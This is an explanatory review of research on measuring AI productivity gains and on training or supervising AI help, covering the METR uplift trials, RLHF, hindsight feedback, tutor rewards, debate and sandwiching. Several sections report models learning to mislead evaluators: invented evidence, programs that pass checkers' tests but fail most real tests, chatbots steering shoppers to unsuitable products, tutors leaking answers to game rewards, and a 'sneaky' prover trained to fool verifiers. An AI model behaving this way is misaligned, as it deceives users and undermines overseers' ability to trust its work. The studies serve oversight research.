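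Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20. Some developers didn't finish the tasks METR had told them to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

If developers hold back tasks from a trial, the results can leave out much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 2 hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them. AI would save 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would measure a saving of only 2 hours out of 14, or 14%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer chose the tasks before METR assigned them.

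METR estimated that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, but considers the data very weak evidence of its size.

Developers' time is harder to measure when they run several AI agents at once. A developer might start an agent on one task, work on a second while waiting, and return to the first an hour later. If they record the full hour for both tasks, they count it twice. Recording only the minutes they spent directing the agent measures their effort better but doesn't show how soon the task was finished. Some of METR's participants said they found it hard to report their time for this reason.

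METR listed several alternatives, including shorter trials with higher pay and assigning each developer to work with AI on all tasks or none. The second would stop developers from choosing tasks according to whether they might have to do them without AI. But it would probably drive away more of the developers who refuse to work without AI, and it would need more people to detect the same effect.

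### The same task for everyone

Another of METR's ideas was to have the researchers choose everyone's task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

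Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. These times include only active human work, not the hours an agent worked alone. No one had to work without AI, and participants could not withhold tasks that suited it.

The design gives up some realism in return. One task can't show how much Fable 5 helps with research in general, and making a program faster may suit AI unusually well, because an agent can time each attempt and try again. The pilot also compares two models with each other, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI. Still, a developer deciding whether to replace an old model with a new one needs this comparison.

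More participants would make the estimate for this task more precise, but wouldn't make it apply to other tasks. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if the effects of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, repeats of the 2025 trial could find anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase. The range depends on how well that comparison fits software work, but it shows how much variation between settings a single trial's margin of error can leave out.

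### How far downstream to measure

A faster task doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of their time coding and AI makes coding four times as fast. METR (2026) models the effect on their total output as:

uplift = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here *β* is the share of time spent on coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster coding becomes, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions (σ = 0), output rises only 1.4-fold, because the other work soon limits it. If extra code is a good substitute for other work (σ = 2), output rises 2.2-fold. METR doesn't know which value is closer to the truth for AI research, so it tests a range of values.

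People also change what they work on. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value, and shows that the three can differ substantially. For example, an analyst's reports take 5 hours each with or without AI, while a custom chart takes 5 hours without AI and half an hour with it. In a 40-hour week, the analyst produced seven reports and one chart before AI, and produces six reports and 20 charts with it.

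- *Old tasks:* the original seven reports and one chart would now take 35.5 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.13 times.
- *New tasks:* the six reports and 20 charts would have taken 130 hours without AI, an uplift of 3.25 times.

The uplift in value should lie between 1.13 and 3.25. The analyst could have used AI to do 1.13 times as much of the old work but chose the new mix, so the new mix is presumably worth at least that much. Before AI, they could have produced a smaller version of the new mix but chose not to, which suggests that 3.25 is too high. This reasoning assumes that people choose their work well and that twice as much of the same work is worth twice as much, and both assumptions would fail if the analyst made twenty charts that nobody reads.

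Much of a gain can disappear before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Measuring later outcomes comes closer to what matters, but smaller effects are harder to detect. If results varied equally at both stages, detecting an effect one-sixth as large would take 36 times as many people.

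Researchers can sometimes get such numbers without running a trial. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had been using Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout. The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that became part of a project within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to 4.3).

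The merge rate had little room to improve, because Fable 5's users were already getting about 93% of their proposals merged before its release. In a sample of 2,019 proposals, developers had merged 95% of their own, so a merge rarely meant that anyone else had judged the code worth adding. When access returned, developers named Fable 5 in only 27% of their proposals, which would dilute any benefit. Counting merged proposals per week avoids the ceiling, but Hua could do this reliably only for other model upgrades. Developers who switched to a newer model merged 2.4% more proposals per week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. This count could also miss a gain if a better model let developers put more work into each proposal.

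## What models learn when trained on ratings or on outcomes

A grade used only to compare finished models can, at worst, lead a developer to pick the wrong one. Training on the grade also changes the model, because it makes high-scoring answers more common. If people tend to approve confident answers without checking them, a model trained on their approval may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

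### More approval without more accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in two experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models with RLHF, and people judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

In the first experiment, a version of Llama 2 answered two-option questions about long passages, mostly stories, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. In the second experiment, a model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. The students could run the program on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

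The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model that imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This was close to what the students did in a pilot, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

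| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in all three cases. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare how convincing its mistakes were. After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and no longer drifted into arguing for the other option. The programs became harder to read and avoided the errors students looked for first. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

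### A judge that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original training gave the question-answering model little chance to be right. The code cut each story to its first 482 tokens. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened stories, judged that about 89% of those in the training set and 86% in the validation set did not contain enough to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the options and the argument, without the story. When the shortened story was insufficient, the question-answering model could improve its score only by sounding right, because the reward model could not check the answer either. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

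They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, training raised accuracy from about 49% to 72%. They also cut the story again while keeping the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the original drop in accuracy also seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts.

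Of the three cases, Chandna and colleagues reran only the one with Chatbot Arena votes, and they did not have people judge the new answers. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had used the flawed reward intentionally, to imitate evaluators who have too little time to check a long article. They said they had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and that popular training software often cuts long texts. Imitating rushed evaluators is partly reasonable, since a customer who rates a summary of an insurance policy has usually not read the policy. But even someone with three minutes can look up a quotation, which a judge without the story can't do. Hiding most of the story from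 the model being trained also doesn't imitate any weakness in the evaluator.

The human measurements are still valid. People did approve more of the trained models' mistakes, so training against a judge that can't check the facts can make wrong answers more persuasive. The experiment doesn't show that RLHF does this when the model and the judge have the information they need. The faults weaken the programming result less, but nobody has rerun that test with them fixed. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on approval can reward models for misleading people, and a similar problem reached a real product in OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

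Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models for being correct. Accuracy rose, and the models' mistakes misled people far less often than after RLHF, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, the reward depended only on the answer, not the argument for it, and evaluators often found the argument unconvincing and chose "unsure". A model trained this way may correctly tell a homeowner that their policy excludes the flood and still fail to help, because the homeowner doesn't believe it.

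### Feedback after the result

Another approach is to keep asking people for feedback, but only after they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They trained shopping chatbots as follows:

1. A customer tells the chatbot what they need, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer can't.
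2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. A language model simulates the result, for example that the customer gets the television home and finds it isn't 8K.
4. The customer compares this visit with a visit to another shop's chatbot and says which was more satisfactory.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to behave as it did in the preferred conversations.

Their version of RLHF leaves out step 3, so the customer has to judge the chatbot by how they expect the purchase to turn out. The difference can be written as two averages:

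foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the simulating model's beliefs

Here *s* is the true state of the world, such as whether the television is 8K, and U(*s*) is how well the customer's later actions turn out in that state. E is the average over possible states, weighted by how likely they seem.

Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, and buying one is worth 1 to them while buying any other is worth −1. The shop's records don't give the resolution of the cheapest set, and the simulating model estimates a 30% chance that it is 8K. The chatbot says it is 8K, so the customer becomes 90% sure and buys it. The foresight value uses the customer's 90% and is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value uses the model's 30% and is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The claim raises the foresight value but can't raise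 the hindsight value, which improves only if the customer makes a better choice.

This works only if the chatbot can't influence the simulation. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulating model's instructions. The simulation can still be wrong, but the chatbot then gains nothing by misleading the customer about the product.

### What the shoppers got

Liang and colleagues gave each customer's outcome a utility score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 scores 400/500 = 0.8. Even a badly overpriced suitable product therefore scores higher than buying nothing.

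The table shows results for chatbots based on Llama 2. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. PPO trains the chatbot on scores from a reward model, as in standard RLHF, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons.

| Training method and time of feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, after the simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
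| DPO, after the simulated result | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No purchase scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. They were still almost perfectly satisfied with the service.

Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama 3 chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, shopped with one of the chatbots, and rated it out of 5 after making a decision. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

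| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer could have told which chatbot was better from the second ratings, but not from the first. However, the participants were spending imaginary money to meet a requirement that researchers had chosen, and the study covered only ten shopping scenarios.

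The training used no human feedback, even in the condition the researchers call RLHF. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, simulated the results and gave the feedback. To check this substitute, the researchers had 30 people compare two shops in each of ten scenarios. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%, and a single requirement that a product either meets or doesn't is easy to simulate. Simulating what happens to a homeowner who follows advice about flood cover would be much harder.

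Errors in the simulation may matter less than expected. PPO still produced a utility of 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the results, compared with 0.18 when the larger model did. Training on simulated results also had benefits outside shopping. On a set of tests for invented claims, a Llama 3 chatbot averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on simulated results.

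### Rewarding what the recipient can do

Hindsight feedback is still a rating, although a better-informed one. Some researchers skip the rating and reward a model for what its help enables a recipient to do. Arumae and Liu did this in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019), using a system that summarises news articles by highlighting phrases. They made questions by blanking out words in human-written summaries of the same articles. A second network tried to fill the blanks from the highlighted phrases alone, and the system earned more reward when that network succeeded. The reward also covered fluency, length and overlap with the human summary.

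They then gave people an article, a summary and three questions of the same kind.

| Summary | Correct answers | Informativeness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 87.3% | 4.23 |
| Trained with question rewards | 62.3% | 2.14 |
| Same system without question rewards | 53.7% | 1.76 |
| Rival system that writes its own sentences | 52.3% | 2.14 |

People rated the question-trained system and the comparison system as equally informative, but they scored 10 percentage points higher on the questions with the question-trained system. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers divided 80 articles among the four kinds of summary. They therefore tested each kind on a different set of only 20 articles, and some sets may have been easier than others. The questions also had the same form as those used in training, which favoured the question-trained system.

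An adviser needs a different reward, because the person it advises may already have good information. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a model to read a text alongside an existing recommendation and point out what the recommendation had missed. The reward is based on:

added value = best score achievable with the recommendation and the new facts − best score achievable with the recommendation alone

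If a moderator could get 70% of cases right by making the best use of the recommendation, and 78% with the adviser's facts as well, those facts are worth 8 points. The adviser earns nothing for repeating what the recommendation already reflects or for giving facts that aren't in the text, and it gets full reward for staying silent when it has nothing to add. This applies Amin and colleagues' idea of judging an assistant by its marginal value.

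In a test of the adviser, 232 people decided whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and a recommendation based on the views of one demographic group. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of a wider group of annotators. People got 49.8% right without further help and 60.9% with the adviser's facts (95% interval 56.7% to 65.1%). They got 48.2% right with predictions from a model trained to give the answer directly, although those predictions were in theory the most informative help.

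That last result also shows a weakness in the reward, which measures what an ideal decision-maker could do with the information. Real people may do much less. Guo and colleagues had to test their adviser on people afterwards to learn that it helped.

### Tutors that give away the answer

Training quickly finds the shortcut of telling the student the solution. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor on conversations with a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B. After each conversation, the student tried the same mathematics problem again with the conversation still in view. The tutor's reward was:

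reward = student's success rate − λ, if an AI judge rejects the teaching

reward = student's success rate, otherwise

The judges reject conversations in which the tutor gives away the solution or otherwise teaches badly, and λ is the penalty for a rejection. Suppose a student succeeds 90% of the time after seeing the solution and 60% after good hints. With no penalty, the tutor's reward is 0.9 for giving the solution and 0.6 for hinting. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the reward for giving the solution to 0.4, so hinting becomes the better strategy.

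| Tutor | Gain in student's success (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The largest penalty nearly stopped the leaks, but student success fell by 15 points. Much of that drop may not be a real loss, since copied solutions counted as success.

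In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried to fix the test. Their simulated student gets a new problem that needs the same method, and it can see its own messages from the earlier conversation but not the tutor's. The tutor should then gain nothing extra by giving away the solution to the first problem.

Without a further rule, the tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, and the student gained about as much as with the rule. Giving away the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. Macina and colleagues therefore required that everything the tutor says be correct and that it not give away the solution. A conversation that fails either condition gets a fixed penalty, whatever the student scores. Because giving away the solution no longer improves the student's score, the researchers didn't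 have to balance this penalty against learning, and the same setting worked for tutors of several sizes.

After training, the tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, although the reward did not explicitly include this. But it no longer withdrew its support gradually, for example by assigning independent work. That kind of teaching helps students over many problems, and each training episode covered only one. Outcome-based rewards only train a model to produce benefits that appear by the time of the test.

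Neither study tested its tutor on real pupils, and the simulated student doesn't learn as a pupil does. Training never changes it, so its later answers differ only because of the text it is given. Even with the tutor's messages hidden, the test is closer to an exam taken with the student's own notes than to one taken from memory a month later.

A better simulated student may produce a better tutor. *StudentSim* (2026) rewarded a chess tutor when its advice led a simulated student to choose a stronger move. Competitive players rated the tutor higher when it was trained with a purpose-built student simulator than when it was trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. The players judged the advice instead of learning from it, so although the tutor was trained on outcomes, the final evidence for it was ratings. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that an easily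 exploited simulator can reward a tutor for the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

### Teaching to the test and avoiding hard cases

A model can also learn to do well on a test without giving help that is useful beyond it. An assistant trained only on flood questions might learn to explain groundwater perfectly but leave out burglary. Testing it on new flood questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same narrow explanation would score well on those too.

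Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows that tests with new questions can still miss faulty work. The students' tests had never appeared in training, but they resembled the two easy tests that had, and faulty programs often passed them. A held-out test needs to differ from the training test in the ways that matter to users. For an insurance assistant, it could cover other risks and other insurers' policies, and use questions written by people who haven't seen the training set.

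Success on some test questions hardly depends on the help. With no text to read, a question-answering network in Arumae and Liu's study filled in 61% of the missing names in the training articles, compared with 15.8% in new articles. It had evidently memorised many of the answers, so those questions gave the summariser little guidance. Macina and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring the student's success on the new problem over 16 attempts before the conversation, and rewarding only the improvement. Because this measurement comes first, the tutor can't increase its reward by lowering the student's starting score.

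An adviser graded on how often people succeed can also raise its score by discouraging those who might fail. Suppose 100 policyholders ask a chatbot whether to claim, and an insurer grades it by the share of claims that succeed. Sixty of the claims are certain to succeed, and 40 have an even chance. If everyone claims, about 80 succeed and the chatbot scores about 80%. If it persuades the other 40 not to claim, all 60 remaining claims succeed and it scores 100%, but about 20 people lose money they were owed.

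The training studies gave their models little opportunity to do this, because the researchers chose the mathematics problems and Liang and colleagues' rule also scored customers who bought nothing. But that rule could encourage excessive caution if a developer used it as a reward. A chatbot that scared every customer away would help nobody, yet it would score 0, higher than the −0.71 of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. In the claims example, the insurer could remove the incentive by scoring all 100 policyholders on the money they were owed and received, including those who never made a claim.

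## Grading help for people who check AI answers

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' story experiment could have checked the answers themselves with more time. Checking is harder for a homeowner whose AI argues that a court ruling overrides the flood exclusion. The homeowner couldn't have written the argument, doesn't know which rulings matter, and might miss a mistake even after a week of reading. Researchers who study *scalable oversight* look for ways to supervise AI in such cases, usually by giving the checker AI help, such as a critique of the answer, a list of relevant quotations or an argument for the opposite conclusion.

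Researchers grade this help by *judge accuracy*, the share of cases in which the checker reaches the correct verdict. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions about insurance policies and gets 80 right. A checker who accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones has a judge accuracy of 78%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 80% but catch no mistakes. Researchers therefore also need the *catch rate*, the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects. The first checker's catch rate is 40% (8 of 20).

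### Borrowing an answer key from experts

Calculating judge accuracy requires knowing the correct verdicts. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test now known as *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which the AI knows more than the participants but experts can still tell which answers are right. The participants reach verdicts with help from the AI but not from the experts. The researchers then score those verdicts against the experts' answers. The participants stand in for people who will one day supervise an AI that outperforms every expert.

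A recent trial used a similar arrangement for work that courts already struggle with. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests a year from debt collectors for judgment against people who never responded to the claim. Staff have about four minutes per case, though the average case file is 55 pages long. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had them check whether cases met seven legal requirements. Some students worked alone, while others saw recommendations from an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with quotations linked to their source pages.

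Students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster with the assistant. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for the two together. The difference between the last two figures is too small to show that the students improved on the assistant.

The answer key came from three law-student research assistants rather than senior lawyers. Working separately, they took about 14 minutes per case and followed detailed guidelines that the team had developed with the court's judges and attorneys. The majority verdict became the key. An answer key can therefore come from more time and better instructions, not only from greater expertise.

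People with AI help sometimes answer less accurately than the AI alone. Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran an early sandwiching test and found that people who consulted a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants could have gained by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

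Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that participants were unlikely to know, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four, and the AI's own answer was right for exactly three. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the AI, which scored 75%. They overruled 72 of its 192 wrong answers. In 40 of those cases they had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies, so they did some real checking. In another 20, the AI had given the right answer this time.

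### Debate between two models

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with each copy taking three short turns, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that had to argue for one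 statement, which was true half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate's advantage over the single adviser is less certain than the improvement within the debate group. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could easily be chance with groups of 92 and 80 people, the sizes implied by the percentages. An adviser that argues for a falsehood half the time is also easier to outperform than an ordinary chatbot, which gives the answer it rates most likely.

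Combining people's verdicts helped more than having them discuss the question. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate and weighted their verdicts by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When people discussed the question in small groups, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Earlier experiments help explain when debate works. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people judge arguments about stories they hadn't read, made by human debaters who had. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024, and human judges were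 right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. In both successful experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see, so the debates also gave the judges new information. Carro and colleagues hid no text, but their debaters knew facts that most participants didn't, so new information may explain part of the gain in their experiment too.

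A simpler version shows people arguments for and against an answer, with no exchange between the two sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
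|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who read the model's full reasoning had the same overall accuracy, 60.4%. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance. They also report that explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but this share was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation.

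Recchia and colleagues found a similar effect with more people. Participants who read arguments for both answers before talking to the AI moved less towards its answer and caught more of its mistakes. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, because the AI was usually right.

### Showing evidence or explaining the answer

People checking AI answers may do better with the source than with any argument about it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% were wrong. One group got the whole article, one got the three most relevant paragraphs, and one got an AI-written explanation without the article. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported accuracy and overall acceptance rates.

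| Help | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | about 84% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | about 98% | about 60% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in how many wrong answers people accepted is far too large for that. It was hidden in the judges' accuracy because most of the facts were right and people with an explanation accepted nearly everything. The paragraphs cut the time people took by more than a quarter, with little loss of accuracy. They worked less well for facts that drew on several parts of an article. People with the whole article did best on those facts, although their lead over people with the paragraphs could be due to chance.

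The test was somewhat biased against explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. An AI asked to look for errors might have misled people less.

A larger project at Google DeepMind found the same advantage for evidence on a different task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid raters whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web for each sentence. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%. When they also saw the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict or confidence, they did not clearly do better than unaided raters.

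When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw everything it produced were 84% accurate, compared with 79.3% for those who saw only the evidence and 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, raters who saw everything were significantly less accurate than unaided raters, but seeing only the evidence did no harm (64.0% accuracy, against 61.5% unaided). Showing raters two opposing outputs side by side, as in a one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt their accuracy.

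Explanations seem less dangerous when people also read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a news claim or do more research. Everyone could open two source documents in the same window, and 64% opened both for every claim. People used wrong verdicts 35.7% of the time, and explanations did not significantly change that rate. But explanations did reduce reading, with participants opening all the documents 83% of the time without a written explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one.

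That study rewarded caution, because participants could always choose "do more research" without penalty. A checker with a queue of cases might skip the documents more often. Jain and colleagues' raters also had quotations beside the AI's reasoning and still made mistakes by following it, so showing evidence isn't enough to prevent overreliance.

### Critiques, checkable answers and smaller pieces

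A checker could also use a list of suspected mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT. For code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported problems that weren't there. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, a benefit that counting only the bugs caught would not show.

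Instead of helping the checker afterwards, developers can train a model to write answers that are easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They had found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow. Their alternative has three parts:

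1. A small model learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" model earns reward for correct solutions that the small model accepts.
3. A "sneaky" model earns reward for incorrect solutions that the small model accepts.

The researchers repeat these steps, so the small model keeps encountering better deceptions. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky model's. Easier checking therefore depended on training the model to be helpful, since the same process also made the sneaky model better at fooling people.

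In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a way to make mistakes in AI-written programs easier to repair. They split each program into pieces that each handle a simpler subtask, so that a person could find and fix the faulty piece without understanding the whole program. They used records of earlier human repairs to learn which ways of splitting a program helped most. In 177 hours of testing, non-experts solved 33.3% more problems and worked 3.3 times as fast, matching experts who had no such help. This test measures more than whether people can judge a program's correctness, because they have to end up with a program that works.

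### From today's tests to stronger AI

Supporters of sandwiching argue that a method that helps non-experts in law, medicine and programming will probably help in other fields too. They can also repeat a test as models improve. If the checkers stay the same but their accuracy falls each time the AI gets stronger, developers will have a warning before experts can no longer write the answer key.

There is already some evidence of such a decline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Engels and colleagues in which weaker models supervised stronger ones in four games. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model got stronger.

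Replacing the human judge with a weaker model would make these tests cheap enough to run on every new system. However, Carro and colleagues found that models responded to debates differently from people. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Most of these judges started with far more knowledge than the human participants, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall. A developer who tested debate only on models could wrongly conclude that it doesn't help people.

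Debaters can also learn to exploit a particular judge. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained with a weaker model as judge did this, even though the training improved accuracy in mathematics. A test with untrained debaters would not reveal this problem.

Results may not hold even for the same checkers a few months later. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the sentences that the AI found hard, evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the fact-checker's full output made raters less accurate. Developers who keep using a tool because it helped beginners could be making experienced staff less accurate.

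### When experts disagree

Sandwiching requires experts who know the answer, but oversight matters most for tasks where even experts may not know it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants benchmarks that include tasks "without uniquely verifiable solutions, like research advice". It is particularly concerned about AI systems that people use for AI research.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark from one such task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion,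 agreement was 68%.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The 77% applies to the clearest cases, not to safety proposals in general. It is also an indirect estimate, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

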